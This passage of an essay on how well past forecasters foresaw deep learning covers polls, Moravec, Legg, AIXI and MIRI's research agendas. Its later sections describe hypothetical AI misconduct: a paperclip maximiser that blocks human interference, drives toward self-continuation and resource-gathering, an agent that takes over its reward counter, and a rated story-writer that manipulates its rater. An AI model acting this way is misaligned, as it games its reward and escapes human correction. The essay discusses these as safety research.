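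Dates also make a large difference to how much credit a forecast deserves. Two people in 2005 might both give neural networks a 20 per cent chance of taking over within fifty years. One spreads it evenly, at 4 points per decade, while the other puts 15 of her 20 points on the 2010s. When neural networks take over in that decade, she has given the outcome 15 per cent and he has given it only 4, although they agreed completely about what would work. A forecast without a date can never be proved wrong, so it deserves little credit when it comes true.

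Most old forecasts contain no probabilities, so historians have to estimate them from words such as "likely" or from what people did. Actions are a poor guide, because a researcher may spend her career on a method she thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of working if success would be valuable enough. Gwern argues that society benefits when some people retry ideas that have failed before, since such ideas occasionally work. A person or company that backed the winning design may therefore have thought it unlikely to succeed.

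### Lucky prophets and vague predictions

Suppose that 20 people each back one of ten possible designs at random, and one of the ten wins. Each person has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If 20 forecasters guess at random, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right, at least one will usually be right, and on average two will be, even though none of them had any insight. Real forecasters do not choose at random, and they influence each other. If all 20 made the same guess, the chance that any of them was right would fall to 10 per cent. But far more than 20 people have written about the future of AI, so a single correct forecast proves little about whether a design was foreseeable.

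Repeated success is better evidence. Someone who guesses at random has a 1 per cent chance of being right about two unrelated questions of this kind, and the chance that at least one of the 20 guessers is right about both is about 18 per cent. A forecaster's reasons also matter. If she said that neural networks would outperform other methods once computers became fast enough, and they did, she probably understood something that a lucky guesser did not.

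Choosing the forecasts before looking at the outcomes also helps, because the misses then count along with the hits. Otherwise the sample is prone to survivorship bias, since people mostly remember the successes. Muehlhauser (2016), for example, in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, compared the claims in a well-known book of long-range forecasts with later events.

Vague predictions are a related problem, because many different designs would make them true. "Future machines will learn from experience" fits deep learning, but it would also have come true if the dominant method had been support vector machines or programs that revised their own rules. If nine of ten equally likely designs would have made the prediction true, someone with no insight had a 90 per cent chance of being right. Someone who knew the future would have been certain to be right, so the likelihood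 ratio in favour of insight is at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. If only one of the ten designs would have made the prediction true, the ratio could be as high as 10. Before giving credit for an old prediction, one should ask which other outcomes would also have made it true.

### Hindsight bias

People who already know what happened find it harder to judge what could have been foreseen. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975 with short passages about unfamiliar historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants judged how likely each of four outcomes had been, and some of them first read a report of which one had occurred. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the study, shows that participants rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, even if the report was false. They were largely unaware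 that the report had influenced them. In further experiments, people overestimated both what they would have known without the report and what others had known.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of hindsight bias, with 890 participants, and two failures. But an experiment on patents found a strong effect on a question much closer to whether AI designs could be foreseen. Patent law requires juries to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, gave mock jurors a technical problem and told only some of them what the inventor had come up with. Those who knew the invention were much more likely to call the solution obvious. Warning jurors about hindsight bias did not eliminate it.

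If a warning is not enough to count as foresight, historians of AI have to rely on what people wrote before the outcome and on evidence in print at the time. They should give less weight to people's later memories of having expected the outcome. Memories of having been wrong, such as Gwern Branwen's admission that GPT-3 surprised him, are more trustworthy, because hindsight bias would have made him more likely to remember expecting it.

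## What researchers and forecasters expected before deep learning took over

Polls taken before the outcome avoid both hindsight bias and survivorship bias. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report the best poll from this period in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013, and 170 answered. They asked which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. The table leaves out six of them.

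| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from brain research | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Something nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
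| Nothing will ever work | 17.8% |

An integrated cognitive architecture joins separate modules, such as memory and planning, in one program. Whole brain emulation would copy a brain into a computer in fine detail. Algorithmic complexity theory studies the length of the shortest program that can produce given data. It underlies AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

Neural networks came fourth in the poll. About 67 people ticked them, only about 14 fewer than ticked cognitive science. But respondents ticked between four and five options on average, so a tick was a weak endorsement. Gwern says in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that everyone who really believed in deep learning in 2010 would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room. Most of the people who ticked neural networks were probably not believers in his sense.

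Deep learning needed neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets together, and the published table does not show how many people ticked all three. If the three choices were independent, the share would be

0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355 ≈ 0.05,

or about nine people. They were probably not independent, so the true number may be higher, but it cannot exceed the 35.5 per cent who ticked datasets. Nobody could vote for text prediction or reinforcement learning, because neither was on the list. Müller and Bostrom call the list an "eclectic mix" and attach little significance to the particular options. They included the question partly to make people think about methods before guessing dates.

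The poll may overstate how much support neural networks had before AlexNet, because every answer came after AlexNet's ImageNet result in 2012, although that result was only weeks old when the first invitations went out. In late 2012, the researchers polled attendees of a philosophy of AI conference and of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The following spring, they polled members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI authors. The groups did not differ significantly on neural networks, so there is no sign that the result was changing minds, although the groups were too different to compare reliably.

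The groups polled disagreed about whole brain emulation, which 46 per cent of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors chose. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so the overall result for that approach depended heavily on whom the pollsters invited. The choice of respondents does not explain why cognitive science led. Only 14 respondents came from psychology or cognitive science, against 107 from computer science, according to the results page of PT-AI, the philosophy conference.

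The poll shows that experts had no shared expectation about the learning paradigm in 2012. Hand-written logic had already lost most of its support, and about a third of respondents thought an unknown method might matter most. The poll contains no probabilities, so nobody can score it with the loss formula.

Earlier surveys contain even less about designs. Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in January 2011 (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They asked how closely the first human-level AI would resemble the human brain, but did not ask about approaches. Eight people expected a very close copy, 12 expected substantial inspiration from biology, and 12 expected something as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked what milestone would put human-level AI within five years. Eight of the 24 listed answers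 involved emulating or uploading an animal's brain, and none mentioned neural networks or a program that predicts text.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the 21 respondents to a survey at the 2009 AGI conference strongly favoured designs that combined several paradigms. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that this small group was probably unusually optimistic about dates. Frontier systems since then have instead mostly relied on one learning method for nearly all their abilities.

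### Moravec on computing power

Hans Moravec was a student of John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, when he decided that the field's main problem was slow computers. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that brains were about a million times more powerful than computers. He based this partly on vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-pixel image every second. His laboratory's PDP-10 computer needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Even allowing for work a computer could skip, he thought vision alone required 100,000 PDP-10s.

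In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, McCarthy (1976) doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more computing power, and thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well. He noted that Moravec's figures implied a computer could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate a program that could see slowly.

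This is a strong objection to the claim that researchers already had the right program and only had to run it faster. But Moravec also argued that faster machines would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and the two days needed for each photograph support that argument. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs, and a single pass through them at that speed would take about 6,000 years.

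By 1998 Moravec had a better estimate, again starting from the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reckons that the retina makes a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each. That comes to a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take

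10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2030.

Moravec also thought AI had progressed slowly because researchers' computers had barely become more powerful. Computers became much cheaper between the 1960s and the 1990s, but AI researchers' budgets shrank almost as fast. By his account, they worked on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and on personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s, so the power available to them stayed near a million instructions a second until about 1990. If he was right, thirty years of disappointing results were weak evidence of which methods would work on faster machines.

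The timing of AlexNet fits this account well. Gwern estimates that the computer used to train it cost about $1,500, including two graphics cards made for video games.

Moravec's forecasts about robots were much less accurate. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he forecast that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make possible machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. In 2004 his company was building vehicles that he compared to a guppy. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he acknowledged larger changes to his forecasts. In 1974 he had thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised his estimate of the power required tenfold and moved the date to 2020 or 2030.

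In his estimates, Moravec focused on the computing power needed to run a mind and said little about the power needed to train one. GPT-3's training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. The $1,000 computer that Moravec expected by 2030 would need about 100 years to perform that many operations.

Moravec foresaw what AI would need more clearly than how it would be designed. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), he said that the symbolic school had copied only the conscious surface of thought, and that the rest would require enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. That describes modern systems quite well. But he expected the knowledge to come from robots that evolved in stages, as animals had, so a safety researcher who followed his forecast in 1998 would probably have studied robots.

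### Kurzweil and Schmidhuber

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar calculations about computing power and also predicted where the software would come from. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that better brain scans would let engineers work out the brain's methods and copy them, and that machines would reach human level by 2029. He has so far been wrong about the source of the software, since attention and next-token pretraining did not come from brain scans, though the 2029 date is still open. Neurons did inspire the first neural networks, but that was in the 1940s, long before the scans Kurzweil expected engineers to use.

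Jürgen Schmidhuber is easier to credit with foresight because he built what he believed in. He and Sepp Hochreiter published the LSTM in 1997, and recurrent networks of that kind dominated work on text for several years before the transformer. He was right about the learning paradigm and, for a while, about the network family. But he also worked on general problem solvers that are optimal in theory but, as Gwern points out, would need impossibly large computers. His work on both ideas shows that he thought both were worth trying, but it is hard to tell from it how likely he thought either was to win.

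### Shane Legg in 2009

Shane Legg's forecasts are much easier to score, because he published them every year with dates and probabilities. He was a researcher in London before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with an average of 2028 and a 90 per cent range from 2018 to 2036.

He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine publicly confirmed to do so on the standard test, so his forecast from more than ten years earlier was off by about two years.

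Legg's forecast about design was unusually specific. He thought the brain's reinforcement learning system was already fairly well understood and the cortex was the hard part. He guessed that within ten years researchers would have "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to play the cortex's role in an AGI, meaning layered models that learn to generate sequences. GPT-2 fits that description and came out within those ten years.

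Legg correctly predicted the paradigm and the general kind of model. The methods he expected to lead there were deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation models and slow feature analysis. A deep belief network is a neural network that learns one layer at a time from unlabelled data, and it helped revive interest in deep networks after 2006. But none of the four methods is an important part of frontier systems today, so a safety researcher who had spent the 2010s on them would have produced little of use for those systems.

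He was also right that reinforcement learning would matter, though he says many people had told him it had nothing to do with AGI. He dismissed cognitive science as "shaky and speculative" three years before it came top of Müller and Bostrom's poll.

Two of his other opinions now look wrong. He thought that findings about the brain would quickly narrow the search for a design. He also wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, but the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests that it still was.

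Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, objected at the time that such a narrow range of dates needed an explanation of why other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed both neuroscience and AI closely, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, but he admitted his sample was probably biased. Shulman's objection seems right for forecasts that echo one another in general, since agreement among people who read the same papers adds little evidence.

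In a post of 31 December 2011, Legg kept his dates and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. At the end of 2019, separate networks could do each of these things, but no well-known system combined them. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used one network to hold conversations, describe images, play video games and control a robot arm. It lacked hearing but otherwise came close to what Legg had described.

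Legg was open to more than one design. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports a talk in which Legg presented deep belief networks alongside a program based on AIXI that had learned to play Pac-Man. That year, according to *2009 shane legg funding safe agi*, he criticised the Singularity Institute for wanting a single, provably correct system. He preferred to fund several promising teams and stop funding those that made no progress.

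Gwern lists Moravec, Schmidhuber and Legg among the very few who saw deep learning coming, along with Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. He made the list after deep learning had succeeded, so some of the people on it may have been right by luck. Of the first three, Legg has the strongest case because he gave dates and reasons, and his predictions were detailed enough that some proved wrong.

### A few insights or a great deal of content

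In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. They disagreed partly about its design. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could let a small team build a general system, which would then gather knowledge and improve itself. Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of a vast number of facts and special-purpose tools that many people build up slowly. He defended Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since 1984.

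In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. This DeepMind program had taught itself Go with a fairly simple network and no human games. Hanson replied that success at one well-defined game was weak evidence about general intelligence.

Language models are harder to assign to either side. A few hundred lines of code can define GPT-3's network, which favours Yudkowsky. But the trained weights fill more than 500 gigabytes, and their content comes from text that millions of people wrote, which is closer to Hanson's view. Hanson expected people to enter or build the content piece by piece, and Yudkowsky expected the insights to be about reasoning itself. Neither described a simple method that learns the content by predicting it. Moravec's remark about terabytes of knowledge, made in an exchange with Hanson ten years earlier, was arguably closer to what happened.

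Each side can cite the same system as support for its view because the debate never settled what would count as an insight or as content. If the two sides had specified in 2008 who or what would put the knowledge into the machine, we could say today which side won.

### Why the best method looked like the worst

Gwern dismissed neural networks for years, and has tried to work out whether that was a mistake or bad luck. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern argues that the field was in a trap. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program than by using a general method that has to learn everything from data. Nobody can afford to show that the general method would win at a larger scale, so it attracts little money and few people, which keeps its results poor. The field escapes only when computing power becomes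 so cheap that a few enthusiasts can do the work with almost no funding.

An invented example shows how long this can last. Let C be the available computing power, with C = 1 at the start. Suppose that a hand-built method has an error, in per cent, of

20 + 10 C^(−0.5),

and that a general method has an error of

60 C^(−0.1).

| Computing power C | Hand-built method | General method |
|---|---|---|
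| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 21.0% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0% | 15.1% |

The general method starts to perform better when C reaches about 60,000. If computing power doubles every two years, that takes 32 years, so anyone who chooses methods by their current results will choose the wrong one for most of a career.

*A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes someone who was a graduate student at Berkeley when Hinton spoke there around 1981. The students were so excited that they wrote a neural network from scratch. It learned a toy problem, but it ran overnight and then for another day on the first real one without settling on an answer. Nobody can tell from such a failure whether the method is wrong, the program has a mistake or the computer is too slow.

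In 1998, Hanson asked Moravec why, if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. According to Moravec, the largest supercomputers at the time could do a few trillion operations a second. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet were in about the same range, so in principle somebody with tens of millions of dollars could have trained a similar network in 1998, 14 years before AlexNet.

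Gwern calls this a Catch-22. The right techniques would have justified the expense of a supercomputer, but finding them took countless failed attempts, which nobody would pay to run on one. There was also no labelled image collection like ImageNet in 1998. He also argues that deep learning could not have won decades earlier, even if someone had invented its main algorithms in the 1950s. That claim is hard to test, but Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, gives it some support in a post on the *nature of progress in deep learning*, where he says that Yann LeCun in 1989 would have easily recognised AlexNet's design and training method.

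The way the field measured progress may have made deep learning's success harder to foresee and its acceptance faster once it succeeded. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace deep learning's present dominance to a change in the 1980s in what researchers and funders regarded as progress, with benchmarks at the centre. A shared benchmark counts against a method that is still too expensive to run properly, but it also makes the result very hard to dismiss once the method wins, as happened with ImageNet.

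### Speech and handwriting before 2012

Gwern says he usually trusts trends on graphs but cannot remember one for neural networks, and asks what graph he should have believed. In the invented example, such a graph would have been useful long before the lines crossed. The general method's error falls by a fifth with every tenfold increase in computing power. Anyone who plotted the first few points could have extended the line, as long as somebody kept funding the method while it performed worse than the alternative.

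MNIST is a standard test on which a program has to recognise 10,000 handwritten digits. In 1998 a convolutional network built by LeCun and colleagues got 80 of them wrong. In 2002 a support vector machine built by Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf got 56 wrong, and in 2010 a deep network that Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group trained on a graphics card got 35 wrong. Neural networks were competitive throughout, but these results could not show how much better they would become on harder problems. Even the support vector machine was right 99.4 per cent of the time, so a sceptic could reasonably say that digits were easy.

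Speech recognition was much harder, and the evidence there was better than Gwern suggests. He writes that someone in 2010 might have seen "modest neural tweaks" to the usual systems, which used hidden Markov models, a statistical method for sequences. *Headroom for AI development* says that speech researchers had concentrated on these models for decades at the expense of alternatives. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft kept the Markov model but used a deep network to score the sounds. On recorded telephone calls, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, a reduction of about a third. That was nearly as large as AlexNet's margin in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where its error was 37 per cent below the runner-up's. The speech result was published before that contest, and the problem had great commercial value.

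In 2009, Legg had pointed to another clue, a paper in which graphics cards made training large deep belief networks about 100 times faster. Computers would have needed 13 years to improve that much if their speed doubled every two years.

Gwern's account therefore holds up well for the 1980s and 1990s, when almost nobody could run the experiments that would have settled the question. It is weaker for the three years before AlexNet. By the end of 2011, a well-informed person had reason to think that deep networks would soon outperform other methods at speech recognition, and quite possibly at computer vision.

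She had much less to go on for general intelligence, though the closest forerunner of today's language models was already in print. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues reported that a combination of recurrent networks that predicted the next word had about half the perplexity of a good model built on word counts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each word. They used the networks to help a computer choose between possible transcriptions of speech.

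## AIXI and explicit utility maximisers in early safety theory

About a fifth of the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll thought algorithmic complexity theory would help produce human-level AI. The best-known agent based on that theory is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is a formula rather than a program, and it describes how an agent with unlimited computing power would learn and act in a world it initially knew nothing about. Early safety researchers wrote a lot about AIXI and similar agents, and critics now cite this as a sign that those researchers expected the wrong kind of AI. Whether a particular researcher did depends on how they used the idea.

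### How AIXI chooses an action

On each turn, an AIXI agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 on every other turn.

The agent does not know the rules behind these observations and rewards, so it considers every computer program that could be producing them. It drops those whose output does not match what has happened so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this way of favouring simple explanations in 1964. For each possible action, the agent then calculates the weighted average of future reward over the remaining programs, and takes the action with the highest average.

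Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes all this in one line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here k is the present turn and m the last turn of the agent's life, while a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. U is a computer that can run any program, and q is a program that represents one possible environment. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given these actions, print exactly these observations and rewards. The square bracket is the total future reward. The alternating "max" and Σ represent planning, because the agent can choose its own action on each future turn but has to average over the environment's replies.

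Suppose the agent has two buttons and only two programs fit its experience. Program A is 3 bits long, and pays 1 for the left button and nothing for the right. Program B is 5 bits long, and pays 1 for the left button and 4 for the right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A has 80 per cent of the total and B has 20 per cent. With one turn left, the left button is worth 1 and the right button is worth

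0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8,

so the agent presses left. With two turns left, pressing left twice earns 2. If the agent presses right first and A is true, it gets nothing, drops B, presses left and ends with 1. If B is true, it gets 4, presses right again and ends with 8. Pressing right first is therefore worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4,

and the agent presses right, although this will probably pay nothing on the first turn. The formula has no term for curiosity. The agent explores because it has time to use what it learns.

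### Why nobody can run it

There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of these. If a program has printed nothing for a million years, the agent cannot always tell whether it will ever print the right observation.

Hutter called AIXI "limit-computable", which means that a computer could keep revising its answer and would eventually settle on the right one, though there would be no way to tell when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI itself is not limit-computable, and that only versions that come close to the highest expected reward without reaching it are.

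*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a version of AIXI, called AIXItl, that makes the calculation finite by limiting the length and running time of the programs. The calculation is still infeasible in practice, because there are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text.

Joel Veness and colleagues built a much rougher approximation of AIXI in 2011. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple predictors from data compression, and full planning with a sampling method that had worked well in computer Go. The resulting program learned noughts and crosses, a small version of poker, and Pac-Man without anyone telling it the rules. Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of this program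 might do it. Three years later DeepMind, which Hutter's former student Shane Legg had co-founded, reported human-level play on many Atari games, but it had used a deep neural network instead of a variant of Veness's program.

### A forecast, a limiting case or a recommendation

A writer can use AIXI to predict how engineers will build AI, to study what any sufficiently capable agent would be like, or to argue for what engineers ought to build. The success of neural networks counts directly against the prediction. AIXI is useful for the second purpose, as an idealisation, as long as real agents behave more like it the more capable they become. The argument for what engineers ought to build can still be good advice even if they build something else.

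Hutter came closest to a forecast. He thought AI had gone wrong early by relying on deductive logic, and he saw existing methods as approximations of AIXI. He hoped that theorists working down from the formula would meet engineers working up from practical programs. But he also called the future rate of progress "virtually impossible to predict", and he was recommending a research goal when he described AIXI as a gold standard that practical programs should aim for.

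Yudkowsky (2015) explicitly used AIXI as a limiting case. He compared it to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics lesson, which is "not realistic" but which students must understand before they can handle anything more complicated.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly treats the ideal agent as a standard that real systems can only approximate. Its best-known example is an AI told to make paperclips. As Burden recounts it, the AI turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and prevents people from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for only one million does not help, because the AI can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and so turns the planet into a machine for counting them.

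The counting example rests on two general claims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and his instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals give a system reasons to stay in operation and gather resources. Neither claim depends on how the system works inside, so Bostrom did not need to predict its design. But the example also needs a strict maximiser, for which a tiny increase in certainty is always worth any amount of effort. An agent content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success would stop counting. Burden points out that people do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence cannot require maximising.

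### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Yudkowsky also made recommendations in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which described the design features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need. It would be unfair to give the document much weight, because he later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is a better guide to his views. He objected to neural networks because users could not tell how they reached their decisions. He also objected to evolutionary programming, which improves programs through random changes, because it did not preserve the AI's goal exactly. He expected a safe AI to rewrite itself many times, so its goal had to survive every revision. He most feared that researchers would develop powerful, mature techniques but could not use them to build a safe AI without redoing three decades of work.

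The chapter does not predict that neural networks would fail, and his worst case could only happen if techniques like them succeeded. He was more dismissive in a blog post of the same year, where he complained that people still promoted neural networks as revolutionary after 30 years without real AI, but he added that this record did not prove anything in particular. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can score him against Legg, who bet on layered learned models a year later. Still, neither text seems to show that he expected neural networks to succeed.

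By 2023 he had clearly changed his mind about what would work, though his complaint about opacity had hardly changed in 15 years. In a TED talk he described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers, and guessed that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". He called this a wild guess. It allows that existing methods may already be enough, and it gives no date. It would also be hard to prove wrong, because there is no agreed way to decide whether reasoning models, for example, were a breakthrough of that size.

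### MIRI's 2014 agenda

In December 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein accepted that most of the work of making advanced AI safe could hardly begin before anyone had a working design. To avoid the foresight discount, they looked for problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. A year later, MIRI explained that it chose such problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the task were much easier, for instance if computing power were plentiful and the goals were very simple.

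The agenda's model for this was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by working through the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is far too large to build, but Shannon's description gave programmers the right way to think about the problem, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence.

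AIXI was the closest model available, and much of the agenda discusses its faults. AIXI is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about. AIXI also has unlimited time to think. A real reasoner has limited time, so it could have the complete plans of a complicated marble run and still be unsure where the marble will come out.

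The fault most clearly relevant to safety is that AIXI maximises a reward it receives through its own inputs. If people who wanted diamonds connected the reward to a diamond counter, an agent that took control of the counter could collect the maximum reward without making any diamonds. A utility function defined over diamonds themselves would remove this incentive, but somebody would have to define "diamond" in a way that still worked after the agent revised its theory of atoms. Because AIXI maximises only reward, it is a special case of a utility maximiser. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the mathematics for extending it to other utility functions.

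This agenda was not a forecast that engineers would build AIXI, but the chess analogy relies on practical AI being the same kind of thing as AIXI. Practical chess programs did resemble Shannon's ideal program in this way, because they searched part of the same tree. Nobody knew in 2014 whether practical AI would have that relationship to AIXI. The agenda also included the problems of how to specify good goals formally and how to build an agent that would reliably pursue them. These problems make most sense if the goals are a separate part that somebody writes, which a trained network does not have.

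### Karnofsky's tools and MIRI's turn to machine learning

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already questioned the focus on agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique from May 2012, he distinguished agents from tools. Both work out which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user and lets them decide. Google Maps, for example, finds the fastest route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that developers would naturally build advanced AI as a tool, that this would be much safer, and that the institute had overlooked the possibility.

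Yudkowsky replied that people could not reliably check the plan of a system much better at planning than they were, and that getting the system to present its plan honestly would raise many of the same safety problems. In 2016 Gwern added the economic argument that agents would outcompete tools because they would not have to wait for a person to approve each step.

Karnofsky was right about products for a while. In 2022 ChatGPT answered questions and left its users to act on the answers. By 2026 the leading products also worked for long stretches without supervision, which is consistent with Gwern's argument. Karnofsky was less right about system design, which the dispute was mostly about. The tool he described still calculates which action would maximise some quantity, and a network that predicts text does not.

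In 2016 MIRI started a second line of research, on systems like those engineers were building. Jessica Taylor, who led it, set out its assumptions in a talk that became MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that advanced AI would probably still rely on "something like deep learning", and that it might arrive within a couple of decades. She was not confident of either assumption, but thought both plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She took existing systems and imagined them scoring higher and higher on their tasks. Taylor et al. (2016) describe eight research areas that fit this approach.

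One of Taylor's examples is an AI that writes stories and receives a reward based on a person's opinion of them, which is close to how OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with human ratings. She warned that such a system might plagiarise, or manipulate the person into giving a bad story a high score. Her other examples are further from what happened. For instance, she discussed making a system imitate people by training it against a second network that learns to distinguish its work from a person's, but frontier models learned to imitate people by predicting their text.

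The 2016 agenda got the learning paradigm and part of the training recipe right. But it came out four years after AlexNet and in the same year as AlphaGo, when it took much less foresight to expect deep learning to continue than it would have in 2008.

### What language models did not match

Nobody wrote a utility function for GPT-3, and the network does not search for the action with the highest expected reward. Its training minimised a loss, but the finished network does not need to calculate that loss. If a model shows something like a goal in conversation, training produced it, and the developers have to discover it by testing.

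This is a bigger gap than the difference in mathematics. AIXI cannot acquire a goal that its designers did not choose, because the reward is a term in the formula. Someone who studied only AIXI would worry about choosing the wrong reward, but would have less reason to worry that a good reward could produce a system that pursued something else.

Language models also made some of the old examples look odd. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) argues that it is hard to imagine Claude or GPT-5 counting a user's paperclips until it had consumed the world, because these models learned by imitating people and so have roughly human goals and ways of reasoning. A model asked in ordinary English for a million paperclips will also usually understand what the user would not want.

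### Prediction, compression and the Hutter Prize

AIXI's other half has held up much better. Without actions and rewards, it becomes Solomonoff's predictor, which forecasts the next symbol by averaging over all programs that fit the text so far. Let M(x) be the probability that this mixture gives to a text x, and P_q(x) the probability from one program q in the mixture. Since q has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)),

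M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) P_q(x).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P_q(x) + ℓ(q) ln 2.

The left side is the mixture's total loss on the text, the same quantity that developers minimise in next-token pretraining. It can exceed the loss of program q by at most 0.69 for each bit of q's length, no matter how long the text is. If a program of 1,000 bits could predict English well, the mixture's total loss over an entire library would be at most 693 higher than that program's. Pretraining uses one large network instead of all possible programs, and it has no such guarantee.

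A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a compressor can store a symbol to which it gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of 50 per cent takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 2 per cent takes 5.6. In 2006 Hutter used this fact to set up what is now known as the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a sample of Wikipedia. He reasoned that a program has to find the regularities in a text to compress it, and that the best possible compressor of an encyclopedia would have to "understand" what it contained.

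This was 14 years before GPT-3, and few forecasts from the period come as close to its training objective.

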